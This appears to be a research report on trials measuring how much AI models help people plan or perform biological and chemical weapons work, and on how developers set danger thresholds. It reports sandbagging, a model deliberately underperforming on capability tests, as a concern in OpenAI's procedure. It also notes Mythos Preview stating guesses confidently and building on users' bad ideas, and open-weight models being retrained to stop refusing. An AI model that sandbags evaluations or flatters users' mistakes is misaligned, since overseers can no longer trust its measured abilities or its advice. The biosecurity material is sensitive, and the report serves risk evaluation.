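Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic had registered two results that it would treat as an important signal: uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first. Its ten users had an average score of 0.67 and needed about 0.68. If one of them had scored 0.1 higher, the average would have been at the threshold.

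The trials also gave people different amounts of time, with four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The extra time helped the control group too, so Anthropic rightly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. Compared with the Opus 4 controls, Opus 4.5 would have shown uplift of about 2.4 times, well above the threshold.

In the next trial, in 2026, Anthropic compared 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview with 10 who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and 6 who had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours over three days. The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group. Anthropic gives the average scores only in a chart, and published readings of it put them at about 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 or less without it. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, against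 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The best had two, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

People who used Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people who used the older Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6, in Anthropic's figures for this comparison). But the Opus 4.6 group also had one day less, and with ten people in each group, a difference of one mistake could easily be chance.

Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the limit of 4.5 that Anthropic had registered for the Opus 4.5 trial, but by then Anthropic was using a much stricter benchmark of 1.8. There is a reasonable case for the stricter figure, because a single critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, so the number of protocols with none matters more than the average. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent of the others, an average of 4.3 would imply that about 0.7% of protocols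 have none, since (1 − 4.3 ÷ 18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.007. An average of 1.8 would imply about 15%. Real mistakes cluster, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show that average scores can improve a great deal while the number of workable protocols stays near zero, and that this number could rise quickly once the average gets low.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols from the biologists who used the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a model-only group in every trial, because it shows whether the person contributes anything or only passes on what the model wrote. Five runs are not many, but the biologists seem to have added little here. If that result holds, it is worrying, because someone with far less training could also pass on what the model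 wrote.

The remaining critical mistakes are partly mistakes of judgement. In separate testing, specialists found that Mythos Preview tended to suggest elaborate approaches over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established steps, and often built on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. A biologist might catch some of these errors, probably more than a novice would.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that non-experts using Claude Mythos 5 did significantly better at planning for chemical weapons than a group with only the internet. In a separate exercise on novel biological threats, five teams used the model, and all five plans still had critical gaps.

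### Amazon's larger trial

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much bigger trial on an unnamed model before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 completed usable plans across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

The researchers wanted people with a little scientific training, which in most of the scenarios meant at least one relevant college course but no degree in the field. They excluded complete beginners because they doubted that beginners could act on a model's instructions. Trained scientists were also excluded, since they might manage without a model, and a good plan from one of them would be weak evidence of uplift. The nuclear scenario had no minimum course requirement because ordinary physics courses teach little about weapons.

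Each participant received a roughly one-page profile of a fictional attacker, along with a target, a weapon and a budget. In the biological scenario, a lone attacker with $7,500 aimed to cause serious infections in at least 100 people. Participants had to explain how the attacker would obtain materials, produce the weapon, deliver it and avoid being caught.

The researchers divided the participants in each scenario into three groups. A control group planned for six hours with a conventional search engine, and a treatment group planned for six hours with the model. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising its plans with the model.

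This allowed Gupta and colleagues to measure two kinds of help. Generative uplift is their term for help with writing a plan from scratch. They measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans people wrote on the first day without the model. In biology, they compared 49 plans with 90. Revisionist uplift is help with improving an existing plan, and they measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

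They set their rule for "material" uplift before the trial. On at least one measure of quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the scale, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It had to meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and again for revised plans.

Only the radiological scenario met the rule, mainly because the model helped people write more technically sound plans from scratch. The biological scenario showed the least uplift of the four. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but not the science. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters in response to the radiological result, and a repeat of the trial showed no material uplift.

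The graders also rated the model's instruction, judging it expert level or better in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. Neither scenario showed material uplift, so good instruction apparently did not improve the students' plans much within a day.

The biological result is better evidence than RAND's, because the groups were several times larger and the marking was blind. But the rule is strict and could miss a real effect. On any one measure, a model whose true effect was exactly 10 points would show a gain below 10 about half the time by chance, and it has to meet the rule in both comparisons. The correction for multiple comparisons makes this harder. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report the uncorrected figures as well.

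The test of revised plans had no group that spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement might have come from four more hours of work. The radiological finding is therefore a little less secure, but the biological one is more convincing, since people who had both the model and the extra time still did not improve their plans enough to count.

Amazon and Anthropic therefore reached different conclusions about biology. Amazon's stricter rule can't be the whole explanation, because a 38-point gain like the one Anthropic measured for Opus 4 would easily exceed a 10-point threshold. Amazon's model may have been less useful for this task. Anthropic's participants also had up to two days instead of six hours, which gave them more time to learn how to use the model and follow up its suggestions. Someone planning a real attack could take months, so the longer trials are probably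 the better guide.

### Compared with what?

Most of these trials used the internet as the baseline. Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This estimates what AI adds in total, but the comparison is increasingly artificial, because someone who could not use Claude in 2026 would probably use another model.

Reflection, which released its model Beam with open weights (the files that let anyone run and modify it), tested what Beam would add to the models people could already download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial with 20 participants who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They spent five hours writing a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus and could consult only their assigned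 model. The trial had no group that used the internet without a model.

The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points, 16 times the Beam users' 0.4, but most of that difference came from one person. This Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total, and without them the group's average would have been 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Reflection concluded that Beam had a slight safety advantage and that neither model gave novices material uplift. The first conclusion rests almost entirely on one participant. The low scores support the second, even without an internet-only group, because they limit how large the uplift could have been. If people with the model average 0.4 points, the model cannot have raised their average by more than 0.4 points, whatever they would have scored without it.

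Averages can mislead here, though, because the person who scored 56 matters most to the risk of a rare catastrophe. With one success in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, and even 1% would be a lot of people if many tried.

Refusals may also have affected the result. In one of SecureBio's tests, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. Reflection does not report removing Beam's safeguards for the trial, so some Beam users may have scored zero because the model refused to help rather than because it lacked the ability. When a company runs a model on its own servers, testing it with refusals in place at least shows what help ordinary users would get. Such a test is less informative for an open-weight model, because people who download it can retrain it to stop refusing.

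A trial can measure both what AI adds altogether and what a new model adds to an older one if it includes a comparison group for each. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview did this, with one group using only the internet and another using Opus 4.6. The drawback is that each extra group needs enough people to give a clear result, and Anthropic's internet-only group had six.

### How much depends on the graders

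Unlike an exam question, a plan for an attack that nobody has carried out has no answer key, so its score is a specialist's opinion of what would happen if someone tried it.

Gupta and colleagues marked plans more carefully than most researchers. At least four specialists marked each plan: two with technical knowledge of the weapon and two with experience of terrorism, policing or military operations. If their scores were too far apart, another specialist joined them. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the plans were marked, but they could not remove every trace of a model's writing style. A specialist who recognised that style might have marked the plan differently.

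Even with these precautions, the two kinds of specialist disagreed widely about the chance that each biological plan written with the model would cause mass casualties. The technical specialists' estimates averaged 2.6%, and the operational specialists' averaged 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which put the model below their threshold of 4%. They based that threshold on the historical record. Of 89 known biological plots, four had caused ten or more casualties and none had caused 100. If they had averaged the two groups' figures, the result would have been about 11%, well above the threshold. The model would still have passed the other half of the test, which set a threshold of 26% for the chance of delivering the weapon at all.

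Neither group of specialists is obviously right. A microbiologist may see technical errors that a former police officer would miss, and the officer may know how often plots succeed despite errors. Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking which plans worked.

Rubrics differ as well. Deloitte revised its rubric for the Opus 4 trial. Marks under the old version were no longer comparable, so Anthropic also reported a new figure for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Reflection had a single specialist apply its rubric, and left several key steps out of it so that it could not help an attacker. This is sensible for security, but a plan could score well and still lack an essential step.

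Only a few organisations do this work. Deloitte designed the rubric or marked the plans for Anthropic's trials, and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, helped run Amazon's trial and designed Reflection's rubric. Peppin and colleagues made a similar complaint about the studies available in 2024. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the expertise is rare and much of the material is sensitive. But if a firm misjudges which steps are difficult, the same mistake can turn up in several trials.

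### Plans that nobody carries out

Gupta and colleagues call the gap between a written plan and a real attempt an irreducible property of this research, because no one is allowed to test the plans by carrying them out. It isn't clear which way the gap biases the results. Written trials can exaggerate the danger, since participants never have to find a supplier, keep a secret for months or work with their hands. They can also understate it, because a participant hands in the plan and stops, whereas an attacker whose first attempt failed could describe the failure to the model and try again. A critical error in the plan might therefore delay the attacker by a few weeks rather than end the project.

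For biological weapons, the missing laboratory work is probably the largest part of the gap. Anthropic warns in its description of the Mythos Preview trial that even a protocol with a perfect score would be a long way from a finished virus, because experts also find the procedure difficult.

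## Do models help untrained people succeed in a real laboratory?

How far a beginner can get with a good protocol depends largely on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice rather than from instructions. If that skill takes years to develop, a model that writes excellent instructions adds little to the risk, and written tests exaggerate the danger. High scores on those tests are more worrying if a beginner can learn enough in a few weeks. Scholars were debating this long before chatbots existed.

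### How hard is laboratory skill to acquire?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case that tacit knowledge is an obstacle in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a book about past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons. When it moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant, the staff there still needed years to make the process work, even with written procedures and help from people who had done it before.

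Her other main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with graduate degrees in science. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s but killed nobody with them, and in 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent. The cult's failure is harder to interpret than the Soviet delays because the anthrax it released was a harmless vaccine strain, and choosing the wrong strain is a mistake of judgement more than of manual skill.

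Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. They cite as a counterexample a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But making explosives is different from growing viruses, and one success doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate, but a person with accurate guidance would still have much to do before producing a virus.

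Part of the trouble is that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each of them:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
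| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The estimates draw on the SecureBio team's laboratory experience, about 60 years in total. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that thousands of students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of these students had teachers, and someone working in secret would not. Researchers can use harmless materials to test whether a model can take the teacher's place.

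### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of this kind between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked through laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

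The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. At the start the models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and participants got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it on August 7.

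The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, join pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself, and measure an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues call the cell, DNA and virus tasks the core sequence because making a virus this way requires all three.

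Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a suitable procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't email anyone or post questions on forums. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task.

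| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759, nowhere near statistical significance.

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Neither result is very strong evidence. The second excludes people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the groups. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks besides the main outcome without correcting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false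 positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. But people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more likely.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the final one in joining DNA. But anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people again and are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

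Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, although the raw success rate was slightly lower with models. The estimate is higher because it draws partly on the tasks at which many people succeeded. Using those tasks is reasonable if models help about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but the results for joining DNA suggest that they may not.

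### What a null result excludes

The trial's results are consistent with AI giving no help or a good deal of help, although headlines about trials like this tend to say that it did not help. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates on the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

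A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups. That excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for, the 15 points that specialists had forecast, and the 10 points in Righetti's proposed laboratory threshold. The comparison with Righetti's threshold is loose, because it was meant for graduates working over three months, and most of these participants were undergraduates with 156 hours in the laboratory. Still, models from mid-2025 probably did not give novices uplift on that scale.

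A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice. The power of a trial is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 6.2 × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

where *p₀* and *p₁* are the success rates without and with the model. Suppose models doubled the success rate on the core sequence from 6.6% to 13.2%. The two terms in the square brackets add up to about 0.176, and the squared difference is about 0.0044, so *n* is about 250. Active Site had about 77.

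| Success without models | Success with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 50 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 250 |
| 6.6% | 8.7% | about 2,000 |

The top row contains the success rates that Active Site assumed after pilot tests. At those rates, the 90% power the researchers wanted takes about 75 people per group, so the trial was large enough to detect the effect they expected. But the tasks were much harder than the pilots had suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate. The bottom row corresponds to their own estimate of a 1.32-fold increase for the core sequence. Confirming that estimate would take 4,000 novices doing eight weeks of laboratory work, and such a trial is unlikely.

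A doubling would matter, however. It would mean about 66 more successes for every 1,000 people who made a serious attempt.

Researchers can increase statistical power without recruiting more people by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty or allowing more time. If 20% of the comparison group succeeded, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But an easier task is usually a worse proxy for making a dangerous virus.

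Five novices completed all three core tasks with only the internet, which counts against the view that tacit knowledge takes years to acquire. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, only about 1% of the internet-only group, or one person at most, would have finished all three. Part of the excess comes from a rule that people had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. The rest suggests that a few able people tended to do well at everything. An attacker could be similarly able, and the average novice's result is weak evidence of how much a model would help such a person.

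### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Models seem to have helped most with cell culture, which is mostly hands-on. People have to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Specialists had expected novices to struggle without a mentor, but over half of those with only the internet succeeded. The model group did no better than the internet-only group at joining DNA, which involves much more planning at a computer, where a language model ought to be useful. These results don't fit the idea that models help with knowledge while manual skill holds people back.

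Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the reason in participants' conversations with the models and in their laboratory notebooks. Participants in the DNA task had to choose the right pieces from a collection before doing anything by hand. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. The original analysis had made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had ordered the correct pieces and only 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong ones.

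That leaves 29 people whose last attempt could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, a hands-on success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. If good advice had led all 60 to choose correctly, and they had succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But the calculation shows how a model's mistaken advice could hide most of the help it might have given.

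Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Some participants may have used the models poorly (40% never uploaded an image), but those who used them more did not do noticeably better at cell culture.

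The trial could overstate or understate what real attackers could do. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and let them attempt tasks separately, so they never had to use the product of one task to start the next. An attacker would have none of these advantages. But an attacker could study at home, ask strangers for advice and keep going after eight weeks, which the participants could not do.

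### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had already run a similar but very small study. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Their task was to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days.

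Three of the five people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished. A chemical test detected the protein itself in samples from three people with the model and two without. The model's apparent advantage was therefore one or two people, depending on the measure. With five people in each group, only a gap of at least four would have been statistically significant in a one-sided test.

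Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. This probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because an expert's hint is more useful to someone without a model. For this reason, the researchers caution against taking the control group's success rate at face value.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop designing uplift trials around statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that careful observation is more useful than classifying a result as "uplift" or "no uplift". In early sessions, for example, they saw a version of ChatGPT that could process video tell people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Such mistakes suggest where a model fails to help users, and perhaps where a developer could limit misuse by having models refuse to explain certain equipment.

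The reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks supports this up to a point, because it explained more about the DNA task than the p-value had. But a developer can't learn from observation alone whether a model adds one percentage point to the success rate or twenty, and release decisions depend on the size of the effect. Recording both observations and success rates, as Active Site did, seems better.

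The Los Alamos team also suggests basing the number of participants on how persistent the imagined attacker is. If the attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the model group should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

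They also recommend picking tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a model can't provide much uplift to people who would succeed without it. This works well if the model has a large effect, but if the effect is modest, hardly anyone in either group succeeds, as happened with Active Site's core sequence. Researchers would have more to measure if they split the work into segments and had everyone attempt each one, including those who failed the segment before.

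### Stronger claims and newer models

Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results than either trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were much more useful than PhD-level experts for working out why an experiment had failed.

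These findings are hard to weigh against Active Site's. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, and it is hard to interpret without the initial success rate. Novices who succeed with a model might also have succeeded without one, as five internet users did in Active Site's study. Hong and colleagues count the institute's work among earlier laboratory studies that were very small, short or both. The troubleshooting result is perhaps the most important of the three because it concerns a skill near the slow end of Jia and colleagues' table.

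All of these studies used older models. No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the evidence about newer models comes from testing the models themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift. That seems likely for the DNA task, where bad advice caused many of the failures.

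However, the best models still often fail to plan a whole experiment correctly. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete experiments for joining and copying DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol, and it failed to solve 14 of the 50 even with ten attempts at each. The plans often failed because of an error that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check, and rarely because the model lacked basic knowledge.

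A novice is poorly equipped to make that check, and might lose weeks on a plan that is only nearly right. But solving 36 of 50 tasks within ten attempts is a high rate for someone who can try several plans and see which one works. Active Site's participants had unlimited attempts, as a patient attacker might, but each failure in a laboratory uses up time and materials.

Models can also learn from experimental results. OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a routine procedure over several rounds of experiments. The task is closer to troubleshooting than any written exam is, but the work tested a model rather than a person using one, so it gives no estimate of uplift.

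Automation could eventually make manual skill less of a barrier for untrained people, because a robotic laboratory can carry out their instructions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system. But the work does suggest that users might in future rely on the tacit knowledge of the people who built the laboratory instead of needing their own.

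### Trials with experts

There also seems to be no published randomised trial of whether models help experienced biologists with laboratory work. Anthropic's trials with experts were about writing protocols. This is a serious gap, because trained people can ask better questions and spot bad advice, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. Anyone who waits for a trial to show uplift in novices could miss when models begin to help a small group of people with degrees in biology.

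METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, helped run the Active Site trial and says in a blog post about it that trials with experts will be substantially harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Work on dangerous questions also needs closer oversight. Experts also vary a great deal. A scientist two years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory might both qualify, and a small trial could easily end up with more of the strong experts in one group by chance.

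Comparing each expert with themselves would reduce that problem. Each would do one task with a model and a similar task without one, and half would start with the model. If the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks is *ρ*, the trial needs (1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2 times as many people as a trial with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, it would need 15 experts instead of 100. But the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and what people learn from a model on one must not help them with the other, which is hard to guarantee in a study of learning.

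### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and concludes that finding people who can organise such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions.

At the same average cost of about $12,400 per person, a trial with 250 people in each group would cost $6.2 million. The total would probably be lower because many costs are fixed. METR adds that once participants are in place, giving them another model is straightforward. That's true if the aim is to learn what current models can do together. To learn what one model adds, researchers need a separate group for it, and each group has to be large enough to give a clear result.

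Time is a bigger problem than money. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and developers usually have only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then developers had released several more.

METR therefore suggests running large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Developers would keep using benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. The Los Alamos team similarly wants researchers to use a few large trials to find exactly where models help people, and then turn those moments into tests that evaluators can give to any new model within days.

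Under both proposals, some models will reach the public before any trial has tested them. METR thinks this may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. This is partly why it wants companies to have stronger safeguards ready before a trial's results are in. A company can tighten safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight model such as Beam, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them regardless of a later trial's results.

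## How do developers decide that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Laboratory trials take so long that developers usually have to decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold using only written tests and perhaps a planning trial.

### The thresholds

Developers can base a danger threshold on a model's capabilities, the computing power used to train it, or the risk it poses, such as the likelihood of an attack. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, considers all three. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and nobody can reliably estimate risk, even though it is what people care about. Most companies have settled on capability as a compromise.

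The main thresholds for biological weapons, in shortened form, are:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-funded team | Develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists |
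| High (OpenAI) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Critical (OpenAI) | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the engineering of a regulated or novel one without human help |
| Critical capability level (Google DeepMind, May 2025) | Someone with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
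| Industry consensus (Frontier Model Forum) | People with limited scientific expertise | Obtain, produce or use a biological threat |

Anthropic's definitions come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google DeepMind has revised its framework since May 2025.

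The definitions are similar, and all of them depend on a vague word. A model's help has to be "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what that means. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or one that enables all of them. Applied to the roughly 131,500 people who earned biology degrees from American universities in 2022, the first reading would mean about 13 people and the second would mean all of them.

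Some companies' thresholds also require that people succeed reliably with the model's help. Amazon's applies to a model that lets a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and one of Meta's applies to small groups that can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory procedures. Suppose a model raised a science graduate's chance of success from 0.1% to 5%. Most people would call a fiftyfold increase significant, but someone who fails 19 times out of 20 does not succeed reliably. The model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

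The companies also disagree on a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while Amazon compares it with whatever is publicly available now. In May 2025, Anthropic's definition specified the online resources of 2023 and an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Its current definition of CB-1 mentions neither.

Even the same label can mean different things at different developers. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI rates a model that helps a novice with a known weapon only "High", and reserves "Critical" for novel threats and full automation.

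### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI has published one of the more detailed procedures. It begins with automated tests that take few enough resources to run on every major new model. For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The questions cover five stages, from the first idea for a biological weapon to its release. OpenAI also uses the biological tests as its indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological weapons potentially more severe.

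The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best software tools available and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, the testers must find a way to overcome this or make a cautiously high estimate of its real ability.

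OpenAI wants its tests to have high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 models, the written test flagged 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 40 of the 80 others, so its recall was 90% but its precision was only 31%.

Now suppose specialists examine the 58 flagged models more closely. They clear 30 of the 40 harmless ones, but also two of the 18 dangerous ones. Of the 26 models still flagged, 16 are dangerous, so precision has doubled to 62%, while recall has fallen to 80%. An early-warning test mainly needs high recall, because a dangerous model it misses may get no further scrutiny. The closer examination can then reduce the false alarms, at the risk of missing a few more dangerous models.

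OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads a report on the test results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a closer examination, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive". A deep dive can include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, tests by outside organisations and wet-lab trials, but none of these is compulsory.

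Test scores matter most at the beginning of this process. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability and stop there. A high score is less conclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, says that some tests can help rule out a capability but that passing them does not establish that the model has it. The group makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

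If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model. No score blocks a release automatically. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The people who do this work can change too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

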